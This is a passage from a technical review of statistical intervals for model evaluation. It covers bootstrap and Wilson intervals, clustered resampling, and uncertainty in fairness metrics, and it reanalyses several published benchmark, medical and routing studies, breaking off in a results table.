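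The number of errors is often a better guide to coverage than the number of items. The normal formula has an exact coverage of 93% with 100 items and a true error rate of 10%, and about 93% with 1,000 items and a true error rate of 1%. Both test sets have 10 errors on average.

Good coverage alone does not make an interval narrow enough to be useful. Anglin calculated how many independent items an Agresti–Coull interval needs to reach a given margin at 95% confidence:

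| True accuracy | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

André and colleagues found that classification metrics typically took about 250 items to reach a margin of 5 points. Segmentation took only about 50, because an outline can be partly right and so gives more information per item than a decision that is either right or wrong.

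The table gives the number of items that enter the metric, which for a detection rate are the positive cases. If 10% of cases are positive and the true detection rate is 90%, a margin of 5 points requires 145 positive cases, or about 1,450 cases in total.

For a paired difference in accuracy, the number of test cases needed depends on how often one policy is correct and the other is wrong. This happens on 6% of cases for policies A and B, so about 350 cases would give a margin of 2.5 points. If it happened on 20% of cases, with the same gain in accuracy, the same margin would require about 1,200.

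Clustering increases all of these numbers. Anglin calculated that, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90%, 400 texts give a margin of 4.3 points if each person supplies 10 texts, but 9.3 points if each supplies 50.

For accuracy, error rates and detection rates in small test sets, the Wilson interval is a good default. André and colleagues, Bowyer and colleagues, and Anglin all found that it works well, and it takes one line of code. For F1 or average cost with few errors, the pseudo-count bootstrap and the Bayesian method are better than the plain bootstrap. These two methods are similar because each adds a small amount to every cell. If they give clearly different intervals, or if changing the added amount changes the conclusion, the test set is too small to settle the question.

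None of the four studies simulated a difference in average cost between two policies on clustered items, although many real comparisons involve one. An analyst can run such a simulation by treating the existing clusters as the population, repeatedly drawing new test sets of whole clusters from it, and counting how often the planned interval contains the known difference. In the simulations by André and colleagues, checking the coverage of one method for one model and metric took between about an hour and two days on a single processor core. Such a simulation can show that an interval is too narrow for the number of clusters or the skewness of the costs, but not the effect of errors or kinds of cluster that are missing from the data.

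## Fairness metrics in theory, simulation and real data

Confidence intervals for fairness metrics are based on far fewer errors than those for accuracy, because the analyst splits the test set by group, and often also by the correct answer, before counting errors. A test set large enough to estimate average cost may contain only a few dozen relevant cases for a comparison between groups, or none.

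### Three metrics and the cases behind them

Suppose a lender tests an approval policy on 1,000 past applicants, 900 from group 1 and 100 from group 2. It lent to all of them, so it knows who repaid.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Difference | Standard error | Variance due to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, all applicants | 630 of 900 (70%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | −24.0 points | 5.2 points | 91% |
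| Approved, among those who repaid | 570 of 600 (95%) | 37 of 40 (92.5%) | −2.5 points | 4.3 points | 96% |
| Approved, among those who defaulted | 60 of 300 (20%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | −5.0 points | 5.2 points | 80% |

The demographic parity difference is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, here −24 points. The disparate impact ratio divides one rate by the other, which gives 46/70, or 0.66. Under the "four-fifths rule", from American hiring guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Approval rates of 5% and 10% fall below that threshold because their ratio is 0.5. They differ by 5 points, so they would satisfy a limit of 0.2 on the difference, which is how *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule.

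The equalized odds difference compares the groups' approval rates separately among people who repaid (the true positive rate) and people who defaulted (the false positive rate), and takes the larger of the two gaps in absolute size. Here it is 5 points. The policy looks far more equal by this metric than by the first two because two-thirds of group 1 repaid and only 40% of group 2 did. Confidence intervals can't be used to decide which of these comparisons matters.

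The standard error of a difference between two rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ count only the cases that enter each rate. For approvals among those who repaid, n₂ is 40, so group 2 accounts for nearly all of the variance, as it did in the comparison of policies A and B.

Small groups also have wide margins of error in much larger test sets. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied ways of correcting a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes, using a test set of 42,138 students. The calibrated model predicted success for 76% of domestic students and 92% of international students, a gap with a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 points. But only 42 students had no recorded gender or one other than male or female. The margin for the gap between this group and male students is about 15 points.

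Clustering reduces the effective number of applicants further. If the 100 applicants in group 2 came from five branches, 20 from each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.15, they would provide about as much information as 26 independent applicants. Five branches would also be too few for a reliable percentile interval.

### Empty cells

The lender's policy wrongly refused 3 of the 40 applicants in group 2 who repaid. If every resample contains 40 such applicants, the chance that a given resample includes none of the three errors is (37/40)⁴⁰, or 4.4%. Group 2's rate of wrongful refusal is then zero, so the ratio of group 1's rate to group 2's, which is 0.67 on the test set, is undefined.

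The undefined replicates belong at the top of the distribution because they are the resamples in which group 2 did best. They make up more than 2.5% of the total, so the 97.5th percentile is infinite and the interval for the ratio has no upper limit. Dropping them and taking percentiles of the rest gives an upper end of about 2.3, which looks like an ordinary result.

Dividing group 2's rate by group 1's avoids the problem. The same resamples then give a ratio of zero, and the interval runs from 0 to about 3.7. The difference between the rates is also defined in all of these resamples. But even the difference is undefined when a resample has no relevant cases. If only three applicants in group 2 had repaid, about 5% of ordinary resamples would include none of them.

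Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found an empty cell in the test set itself. Their model predicts whether people in four East African countries have a bank account, by adding a machine-learned correction to a simple scorecard. They split the predictions into three regions by how much of each prediction came from the scorecard, and compared groups within each region. In the region where the correction mattered most, the reference groups had no positive predictions, so the disparate impact ratio had a zero denominator. Kanziga and colleagues rightly printed dashes and explained that these meant "undefined", not "fair".

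An empty cell instead makes the interval for a difference too narrow. Ferrara and colleagues show this with American census records and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The intervals below are for each group's rate of positive predictions minus everyone else's, in percentage points.

| Group | People | Formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
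| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

In the two large groups, the methods agree to within a point, and Ferrara and colleagues conclude that resampling there adds computation without improving accuracy. In the group of two, the formula and the bootstrap both give an absurdly narrow interval, 1.2 points wide. The model evidently made no positive prediction for either girl, so every resample gives the group a rate of zero, and the interval reflects only uncertainty about everyone else. By the Clopper–Pearson method, two negative predictions out of two are compatible with a true positive rate as high as 84%.

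The results for the four groups are consistent with the exact coverage of 64% that both methods have with 20 items and a true accuracy of 95%, but four examples cannot establish coverage.

A weakness of the Bayesian interval is that it depends heavily on the prior when a group is very small. For the group of two people, its upper end fell from +49 points to between 0 and +4 when Ferrara and colleagues replaced the flat prior with priors based on the training data.

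Their procedure uses the Bayesian interval until all four cells (positive and negative predictions, inside and outside the group) contain at least 30 people, then switches to the formula. Over 20 random splits of the census data, a minimum of one person per cell led to 1,159 findings of unfairness, while minimums from 20 to 1,000 led to between 1,096 and 1,098. The two methods therefore give nearly the same results once cells hold about 20 people, but whether those results are right can't be checked because the true gaps are unknown.

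Ferrara and colleagues also calculated how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. If 90% of the population gets a negative decision, the group needs about 35 members, all of them refused, because the chance of that happening at the population rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. A group of 20 could not show a significant disparity even if every member were refused.

The reported rates for the 42 students in Ontario correspond to 18 who completed their programmes and 24 who did not. One correction method predicted success for all 18, so the bootstrap interval for the true positive rate was 100% to 100%. A Wilson interval would be 82% to 100%. McConvey and colleagues did not treat the perfect score as an improvement, because the method also predicted success for two-thirds of the students who failed, and advisers would never have contacted those students. Another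 method raised the true positive rate from 67% to 72%, a difference of one student.

McConvey and colleagues published the intervals for this group, so readers can see how little evidence supports such changes. The intervals also clearly support the finding that, before any correction, the model recognised a smaller share of the group's successful students (12 of 18, with a Wilson interval of 44% to 84%) than of successful male students (93%).

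Another precaution is to set aside comparisons with too few cases. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tested a classifier that assigns articles of the European Convention on Human Rights to court judgments. They based their conclusions on articles with more than 37 positive cases in the test set, and treated the disparate impact ratio as a diagnostic because it is unstable when a group has few positive predictions. Their threshold can still leave very few cases in a group because it applies to the whole test set. The smaller gender group had only 69 of the 1,000 documents, so it would have about four of an article's 56 positive cases if they were evenly spread. A minimum for each cell, like the one Ferrara and colleagues use, is safer.

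### Absolute gaps

Many analysts report the absolute size of a gap, since a disadvantage to either group may be unacceptable. Suppose two groups of 100 people have the same true error rate of 10%. The signed difference between their observed rates has a standard error of 4.2 points and averages zero over many test sets. The absolute difference cannot average zero, because chance gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. Its mean is

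√(2/π) × 4.2, or about 3.4 points.

As with tuned thresholds, resampling adds noise of its own, and the bootstrap replicates average 4.8 points.

Suppose both groups had 10 errors, so the observed gap was zero. Group sizes vary between ordinary resamples, and only about 1% of resamples would give exactly equal rates. The percentile interval for the absolute gap would run from about 0.1 to 9.5 points, which excludes zero even though the data contained no gap. An interval for an absolute gap can never extend below zero, so its excluding zero is not evidence of unfairness.

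The signed interval, −8.3 to +8.3 points, solves this problem. If the signed gap lies in that range, the absolute gap lies between 0 and 8.3. When a signed interval excludes zero, the absolute values of its two ends give the interval for the absolute gap. In both cases, the converted interval contains the true absolute gap at least as often as the signed interval contains the true signed gap.

The equalized odds difference exaggerates disparity more because it is the larger of two absolute gaps. Suppose each group has 100 positive and 100 negative cases, and the policy's true false positive and false negative rates are 10% in both groups. The equalized odds difference measured on the test set would still average 4.8 points, even before any resampling. Reporting the two signed gaps, each with its own interval, is more informative.

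El Kacemi and colleagues averaged the absolute gender gaps over seven articles and got 14.9 points. With groups of 69 and 931 documents, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 3 points, so most of the measured disparity is not noise. They then retrained the classifier with a penalty intended to weaken stereotypes and bootstrapped the change in each gap on shared resamples. A change can be positive or negative, so its interval can include zero, unlike the interval for an absolute gap. On average over five training runs, 5.6 of the seven intervals included zero.

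El Kacemi and colleagues decided in advance that a reduction of 5 points would be meaningful. The count of intervals that include zero shows that the penalty had no consistent detectable effect, but it does not rule out a reduction of that size. An interval rules that out only if it excludes every reduction of 5 points or more.

### The largest gap over many groups

An audit may report the gap between the best and worst of many groups. Noise raises this figure too, and raises it faster as the groups get smaller. The table shows 1,000 cases divided into equal groups, all with a true error rate of 10%.

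| Groups | Cases in each | Average largest gap, though the true gap is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 27 points |

With ten groups, the bootstrap replicates would average about 13 points, so a percentile interval would be centred even further from the truth. An analyst can check whether the largest gap could be due to chance by shuffling the group labels many times and comparing the observed gap with the largest gap from each shuffle. Finding out which groups are worse off requires simultaneous intervals for the signed gaps.

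Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, explain why the obvious simultaneous bootstrap fails when an audit covers a rich collection of groups. Let ε(G) be the true difference between group G's error rate and a target, such as the overall rate, and let ε̂(G) be the observed difference. The obvious method estimates the 95th percentile of the largest error,

max over G of [ε̂(G) − ε(G)],

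and subtracts it from every observed difference to get a lower bound. But the error in a tiny group does not settle down as it does in a large one, so the tiny groups determine the maximum and the bootstrap cannot estimate its distribution. Even if it could, every group would get the same margin, which would be far too wide for the large ones.

Their first repair multiplies each group's error by the square of its share of the population, so that tiny groups no longer dominate. In practice:

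1. Compute P̂(G), the group's share of the test set, and ε̂(G) for every group.
2. In each resample, compute the new share P*(G) and the new difference ε*(G), and record the largest value of P̂(G) × P*(G) × (ε*(G) − ε̂(G)).
3. Let t be the 95th percentile of these values.
4. Report the lower bound ε̂(G) − t/P̂(G)² for each group.

This is valid in large samples but gives small groups needlessly wide margins. A group with 5% of the cases gets a margin 100 times as wide as a group with 50%, although their ordinary standard errors would differ only by a factor of about 3. Cherian and Candès therefore divide each value in step 2 by a scaling factor proportional to max(P̂(G), p)^(3/2), where p is a small share such as 1%, and multiply by the same factor in step 4. Above that share, the margin shrinks with group size at the ordinary rate. Below it, the margin widens quickly as groups get smaller.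 With p at 1%, a group with 0.25% of the cases gets a margin 8 times as wide as the ordinary rate would give. This extra width keeps very small groups from loosening the bounds for all the other groups.

Dividing each error by the group's own standard error, as in the simultaneous intervals for ten policies, is risky because that standard error is unreliable in a tiny group and can be close to zero in a group with no observed errors. Cherian and Candès found that estimating a separate variance for each group can harm coverage in finite samples, so they recommend one common variance by default.

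They distinguish between certifying a group and flagging it. To certify a group, they need a bound showing that its disparity is acceptably small, and the bounds have to hold for all groups at once. In a synthetic example, they considered 1,275 overlapping intervals of an input variable and a predictor designed to give ranges that contain the right answer 90% of the time. They could state with 95% confidence that, in every interval of length 1, the ranges contained the right answer at least 80.2% of the time.

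The flagging procedure controls the false discovery rate, because a false alarm does less harm than falsely certifying a model as fair. It was applied to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. The procedure flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and kept the expected share of false flags to at most 10%. A group without a flag may still be treated unfairly, because it may be too small for the procedure to detect the difference.

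### Signed gaps and stratified resampling

Signed gaps work well when there are two groups, or a reference group chosen in advance, and each rate is based on enough relevant cases. The bootstrap replicates are then roughly normal and can fall on either side of zero. Signed gaps are easy to misread when a new policy reverses the direction of the gap. If group 2's error rate was 5 points higher under the old policy and is 4 points lower under the new one, the signed gap has changed by 9 points, but the absolute gap has narrowed by only 1. Reporting each policy's signed gap shows the reversal.

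Stratified resampling draws separately within each group, so every resample has the original group sizes. For a group of 100 this hardly changes the interval, because variation in the group's size adds only about 1% to the variance. Its main benefit is keeping very small groups in every resample. Stratifying cannot fill a cell that is empty in the test set. The 100% to 100% interval in *Fairness Theatre*, for example, came from a stratified bootstrap.

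The strata also have to suit the metric. Stratifying by group and correct answer is reasonable for a true positive rate, and it means every resample contains 40 applicants in group 2 who repaid. For demographic parity, as for average cost, fixing the mix of correct answers removes real variation if that mix could differ in a new sample. In the lending example, this stratification would reduce the standard error of group 2's approval rate from 5.0 to 3.2 points.

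Kanziga and colleagues describe stratifying by group and outcome for their fairness metrics, including the disparate impact ratio. This hardly affected the intervals they published. They reported that the model sent 66.4% of rural respondents to the region where the machine-learned correction mattered most, with an interval of 64.9% to 68.4%. The usual formula for a proportion gives 64.7% to 68.1%. Stratifying could affect the disparate impact ratio more, because positive predictions depend heavily on the outcome.

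Their tables of disparate impact ratios and equalized odds differences have no intervals, although their method required them. The omission matters most within regions. The region where the scorecard dominates held about 300 of the 4,705 people in the test set. If Ugandans were evenly spread, about 30 of them would be in that region, yet the table gives their disparate impact ratio to three decimal places. The text and table also contradict each other, an error that intervals would not have revealed. According to the text, every attribute except gender fails the four-fifths rule, but the table gives women a ratio of 0.429 relative to men, which also fails it.

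Clustered data limit how far an analyst can stratify. If each bank branch serves both groups, the bootstrap has to draw whole branches, so the group sizes will vary. That variation is appropriate because a new set of branches would also have a different mix of applicants. Ferrara and colleagues, Cherian and Candès, and the study of joint testing below all assume independent cases.

### Testing accuracy and fairness together

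An organisation replacing a policy may want evidence that the new policy is fairer without being less accurate for any group. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025) use three tests to check whether the new policy is more accurate for the first group, is more accurate for the second, and has a smaller absolute fairness gap. They declare an improvement only if all three tests are significant, so the overall p-value is the largest of the three.

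No correction for multiple testing is necessary. If the candidate is not better on all three counts, at least one of the claims is false, and the test of that claim will wrongly succeed at most 5% of the time. Policy B was clearly more accurate in both groups, but it would not meet this standard because the p-value for narrowing the gap was about 0.075.

For the fairness part, the statistic is

T = |candidate's gap| − (1 − Δ) × |current policy's gap|,

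where Δ is the proportional reduction that the analyst wants to establish, and zero means any reduction at all. The bootstrap recomputes T on each resample, and the spread of T* − T gives the critical value.

The ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for the absolute value of a gap when the gap is zero, because the absolute value function has a kink there. Auerbach and colleagues therefore assume that the current policy's gap is not zero. If the candidate is no fairer, its gap cannot be zero either, so the rate of false findings stays under control in large samples. The bootstrap can still be inconsistent for a candidate that is almost perfectly fair, which could make a real improvement harder to detect, but they report that the test kept reasonable power in simulations of that case. On a finite test set, the current policy's gap should be several standard errors from zero for this argument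 to apply.

The test was applied to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a care programme. The algorithm automatically selected the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. Accuracy for each group was the average number of chronic illnesses that its enrolled patients had in the following year, and the fairness gap was the difference between these averages.

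Auerbach and colleagues trained a candidate on a random half of the patients, tested it on the other half with 10,000 resamples, and repeated this for seven random splits. To claim significance at the 5% level, they required the median of the seven p-values to be below 0.025. Using the median makes it harder for an analyst to search for one lucky split, but it requires this stricter threshold.

| Over seven splits | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
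|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.3 to 6.9 | 7.4 to 7.9 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.0 to 5.3 | 7.3 to 7.4 |
| Gap | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. Each test half had about 24,400 patients, but only about 730 of them would be enrolled, including about 84 Black patients if enrolment were proportional. The improvement was large enough to detect with so few relevant cases, but the weakest of the three results was usually accuracy for Black patients, the smaller group.

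Auerbach and colleagues raised Δ until the test failed, and established that an algorithm could cut the gap by 64% without losing accuracy for either group. They could also establish accuracy gains of up to 9% without widening the gap. These results depended on the hospital's goal. When they measured accuracy by enrolled patients' expected health costs instead of their illnesses, they could no longer show that any candidate improved on the hospital's algorithm.

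## Intervals in published evaluations and reanalyses

On real test sets, resampling whole clusters instead of single items can widen an interval by a tenth or make it three times as wide. Three sources report both kinds of interval, or both kinds of standard error, for the same data.

### Clustered and unclustered intervals on the same data

Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. Clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has ten translations of each mathematics problem. On RACE-H, a reading test, the increase was only from 0.46 to 0.51. If the clustered figures are right, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the true score in about 48% of samples for DROP, 70% for MGSM and 92% for RACE-H.

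*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four language models propose research ideas. Each model wrote one proposal for each of 200 groups of related papers. Another model judged all six pairs of proposals in each group, 1,200 in all. Resampling whole groups instead of single pairs made the bootstrap intervals 11% to 27% wider.

Nandakishore compared the two methods on 200 held-out cases with five decisions each. Resampling single decisions gave an accuracy interval 5.4 percentage points wide, and resampling whole cases gave one 6.4 points wide. Part of this difference may come from the interval type, because the first is a percentile interval and the second a BCa interval.

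| Data | Items | Clusters | Items per cluster | Clustered width ÷ ordinary width | Implied intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| Laya, held-out cases | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 1.19 | 0.10 |
| Research proposals | 1,200 | 200 | 6 | 1.11 to 1.27 | 0.05 to 0.12 |

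The last column gives the correlation that would produce each ratio if all clusters were the same size and the metric were an average. It is only a rough guide for the research proposals, because their metric is a strength score fitted to wins and losses.

DROP has the highest ratio because it combines large clusters with strongly correlated results. If DROP had RACE-H's 3.3 questions per passage, its ratio would be only about 1.5. RACE-H would also have a ratio of about 1.5 if it had DROP's 16.4 questions per passage. The true correlation in DROP may be somewhat below 0.54, because variation in the number of questions per passage also raises the design effect.

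Because of these differences, a benchmark with more questions can have a smaller effective sample size. DROP has 9,622 questions, nearly three times as many as RACE-H's 3,498, but they are equivalent to only about 1,030 independent questions, compared with about 2,900 for RACE-H.

The ratio of clustered to ordinary interval width from one test set is an estimate. On all 400 of Nandakishore's cases, the clustered interval for accuracy runs from 74.6% to 78.7%. The ordinary formula would give a width of 3.7 points, so the ratio is 1.12 instead of 1.19, even though the model and kind of case are the same. The ratios for Laya and for Miller's three benchmarks also describe the scores of single models, so they do not apply to paired differences.

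The wider intervals did not change the ranking of the four models that proposed research ideas. Wang and colleagues got the same order in all 10,000 replicates, whichever unit they resampled. Models next to each other in the ranking were at least 0.52 apart on the strength scale, and each interval extended about 0.13 either side of its estimate.

The judge is a greater source of doubt about that ranking. It compared each pair in both orders, and in 250 of the 1,200 pairs it changed its verdict or declared a tie at least once. Wang and colleagues left these pairs out of the ranking. In the comparison of the top two models, the first won 90 pairs and the second won 38, with 72 unresolved. If all 72 had gone to the second model, it would have won by 110 to 90. That assumption is extreme, and the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues counted unresolved pairs as ties or used a second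 judge. But resampling the pairs cannot show how the judge should have decided them.

Published intervals can be too narrow or too wide. Miller examined Meta's report on its Llama 3 models and concluded that the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta didn't account for clusters. The intervals for tests with fractional scores, such as F1, tended to be too wide because Meta used the formula for right-or-wrong scores, which vary more than fractional scores with the same average.

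### What four policy comparisons resampled

Four studies from 2026 used a paired bootstrap to compare decision policies, each with a different resampling unit.

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a small language model answers every question and passes those it is least confident about to a larger one. Each question exists in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The bootstrap resamples question numbers, so all four versions of a question stay together.

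Ahmed and Namira (2026), in *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition*, compared policies for searching microscope slides of lymph nodes for cancer. To save resources, some policies choose which parts of a slide to analyse at high magnification. The test set had 492 slides from 100 cases at five hospital centres. For the bootstrap, Ahmed and Namira resampled whole cases within each centre.

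*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) compares two policies for discarding predictions from a classifier that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 25-second recordings from wearable sensors. One policy discards the predictions with the lowest confidence, and the other discards those with the highest expected cost. Bench resampled individual recordings to compute the bootstrap intervals.

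In *Routing Beyond Task Categories*, Tariq and Guinan (2026) studied routers that choose which language model answers a biology question. They drew groups of questions that shared a source, separately for each of three tasks.

| Study | Resamples | Main comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossen and colleagues | 5,000 | Accuracy on a reading test when the Qwen3 model passes on its least confident half, minus a random half | +4.7 points | +3.5 to +5.8 |
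| Ahmed and Namira | 2,000 | Share of the smallest tumours' lesions found by a learned policy, minus a reference with full information | −38.9 points | −57.5 to −20.2 |
| Bench | 1,000 | Cost measure for the cost-based policy, minus the confidence-based one, at the highest stroke risk | −$78 | −$85 to −$67 |
| Tariq and Guinan | 2,000 | Accuracy of a router that reads the first answer, minus a random mixture of two models | +1.35 points | −0.14 to +3.47 |

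Hossen and colleagues resample whole questions, keeping each question's four language versions together. This is sound because a hard question is likely to be hard in several languages. It also matches how a new test set would be made, with new questions that each appear in all four languages.

The cases in Ahmed and Namira's data are less natural units for resampling. Each is an artificial patient made up of slides from a single centre, and those slides may come from different real people. Resampling cases accounts for correlation within each case, but it may miss correlation between slides from the same real patient that ended up in different cases.

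In Tariq and Guinan's pilot study, each task had 40 questions, each in its own source group, so their cluster bootstrap was an ordinary bootstrap within each task. In the follow-up study, which the table describes, 144 questions formed 142 groups, so clustering made almost no difference. Questions of the same type, such as those about one kind of DNA sequence problem, could still be related. Tariq and Guinan limit their claims to new questions of types already in the test set.

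The most serious problem is Bench's resampling unit. The 15,377 recordings came from only 24 people, about 640 each, and one person's recordings probably have much in common, including heart rhythm and sensor fit. If everyone contributed equally and the metric behaved like an average, an intraclass correlation of 0.01 would make the standard error 2.7 times as large as with independent recordings, and a correlation of 0.10 would make it 8 times as large.

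By this rough calculation, the $78 saving in the table would stop being statistically significant at a correlation of about 0.10. Another result would lose significance at a correlation of only 0.002. In that analysis, Bench added noise to the signals and assumed the lowest stroke risk, and the cost-based policy did worse by $3.20, with an interval of $2.15 to $6.31.

Bench warns that the intervals describe stability across recordings, not variation between people. Readers therefore have no interval for judging whether the policy would save money for new patients. Resampling the 24 people instead of the recordings would have given an approximate one.

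### An interval that excludes its own estimate

In one of Bench's results, the percentile interval excludes the estimate. With a common classification threshold for both policies, the estimated difference at the lowest stroke risk was −6.86, but the interval ran from −6.85 to −4.33. Bench notes that a percentile interval need not contain the estimate, and suggests that the observed test set gave a slightly larger saving than is typical across resamples.

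That explanation is incomplete. The resamples come from the observed test set, so the replicates of an ordinary average would centre on the observed value. Here they centre about two standard errors away from it, which means resampling itself changes the metric. Ties may be the cause, because Bench's recalibration method can give many recordings the same score. The order in which a program lists tied recordings may then determine which ones it discards, and resampling changes that order.

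Changing the interval method cannot fix this. The basic interval, which is the percentile interval reflected around the estimate, would run from −9.39 to −6.87 and would not overlap the percentile interval. An analyst who finds such a gap between the estimate and the centre of the replicates should find out why before reporting either interval.

### Differences that depend on a few questions

In their pilot study, Tariq and Guinan compared two routers on 120 held-out questions. One used only the type of task, and the other also used six features of the question, such as its length. At the accuracy targets that both routers could meet, both sent every question to Haiku 5.5. The difference in accuracy was therefore zero in all 5,000 resamples, and the interval ran from 0 to 0.

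They marked this interval as degenerate and said that it guarantees nothing about new responses. An exact bound is more informative. With no disagreement on 120 independent questions, the routers could still choose different models for up to 2.5% of new questions, at 95% confidence.

The interval for the difference in cost did exclude zero, but the second router's extra computation cost only about one cent per million questions. Tariq and Guinan acknowledge that the difference, although consistent enough to be statistically clear, is far too small to affect anyone's choice of router.

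They then fixed new routers in advance and tested them on 144 new questions. The comparison policy sent each question to Haiku with 95% probability and to GPT-5.6 Luna otherwise, which would give 85.05 correct answers on average. A router that read Haiku's answer before deciding got 87 right. It called GPT on four questions and gained two correct answers. About 13% of resamples contain neither of those two questions, which helps explain why the interval includes zero.

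A second router based its decisions only on the text of the question and got 86 right, a gain of 0.66 points with an interval of −0.28 to 2.25. It too switched models on four questions, and one switch turned a wrong answer into a right one. About 36% of resamples leave that question out. None of the four switches lost a correct answer, so no resample can contain such a loss, although one could easily happen on new questions. The lower end of the interval is therefore probably too high.

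The second router also cost $0.009 less per 1,000 questions than the mixture (interval $0.003 to $0.013), a saving of about 1%. The 144 questions were enough to establish this small difference in cost but not whether accuracy improved, because only a handful of them affected the difference in accuracy, while all of them contributed to cost.

### Variation that the intervals leave out

All four studies held the trained models fixed. Ahmed and Namira trained their learned policy three times from different random starting points, which gives some evidence of how much holding the models fixed matters.

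They measured the chance that the policy's classifier would rank a random slide with the smallest tumours above a random healthy slide. Compared with analysing the whole slide, the policy lowered this chance by 0.190 in the first training run, with an interval of 0.054 to 0.324. The reductions in the second and third runs were 0.105 and 0.059, and the interval for the third run included zero.

The standard deviation across the three runs is 0.066, about the same as the bootstrap standard error of 0.069 in the first run. Combining both sources of variation would make the standard error for a newly trained policy about 40% larger. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that an interval from a single run could be much too narrow for a claim about the training method.

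The intervals also hold the five hospital centres fixed. A whole-slide classifier labelled 29% of healthy slides as healthy at one centre and 98% at another. Ahmed and Namira consider five centres too few to estimate variation between hospitals, so their intervals apply to new cases from these five centres.

In Nandakishore's study of the Laya model, handing the model's least confident decisions to a second decision-maker gave an accuracy 6.5 points higher than handing over the same number at random, with an interval of 5.0 to 7.9. Nandakishore had no second decision-maker to test, so the calculation assumes one that never makes a mistake, and resampling cannot check that assumption.

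The advantage would stay at 6.5 points if the second decision-maker made mistakes equally often on randomly chosen decisions and on Laya's least confident ones. But decisions that are hard for Laya may be hard for others too. The policy passes 33% of decisions to the second decision-maker. If that decision-maker were right on 90% of the random decisions but only 80% of the least confident ones, the advantage would fall by 3.3 points to 3.2, which is well outside the interval.

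Nandakishore also used an interval to check a published result. The model's publisher had reported a score of 47.1% for "soft accuracy", which gives credit for the probability assigned to each recorded answer. Nandakishore got 50.9% on the official test cases, with an interval of 49.9% to 52.0%, and concluded that sampling noise could not explain the discrepancy because the interval excluded the published figure.

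The conclusion is right, but the interval does little to support it. If the publisher used the same model and the same cases, sampling noise could not make the two results differ, so even a discrepancy well inside the interval would need another explanation, such as a difference in software. The interval would be relevant if the publisher had used a different sample of cases.

### Many unadjusted comparisons

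Hossen and colleagues compared confidence-based routing with random routing for three model families on three tasks. When half of the questions went to the larger model, seven of the nine intervals excluded zero. They state that they did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons.

Approximate p-values from the published intervals suggest that four of the seven findings would survive Holm's correction over the nine comparisons, and that a fifth would narrowly miss. The only gain on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, 1.1 points with an interval of 0.1 to 2.2, would not survive. That result supports the paper's main conclusion that confidence is a poor guide on that test, where the small models were often confident but wrong.

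They also compared two policies for choosing which questions go to the larger model. One sends the half of all questions with the lowest confidence, regardless of language, and the other sends half of the questions in each language. Their accuracy was "statistically indistinguishable" in seven of nine comparisons. The intervals support a stronger statement, because none of the nine includes an accuracy loss of more than 1.3 points from sending the same share in every language.

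The study reports no interval for its main fairness result. Without equal shares, the gap between the languages that used the larger model most and least ranged from 3.4 to 30.3 points. On the test with 204 questions per language, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points if the languages were independent and treated equally. That gap would be smaller if translations of the same question tended to go to the larger model together. Two of the three gaps on this test were below 4 points and could easily be noise, but the 30.3-point gap, on a test with 900 questions per language, could not.

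Ahmed and Namira also did not adjust their intervals for the many policies, budgets and training runs they compared. They report that they looked at the benchmark results many times and that earlier results influenced later choices. To test one policy properly, they froze it and ran it once on 858 held-out slides.

This policy first looks at a slide at low magnification and calls for a full analysis unless the answer is already clear. They set three criteria before the run and met all of them:

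| Quantity | Criterion | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides with small tumours cleared as healthy without a full analysis | Upper limit at most 10% | 0.8% (1 of 130) | 0.0% to 4.2% |
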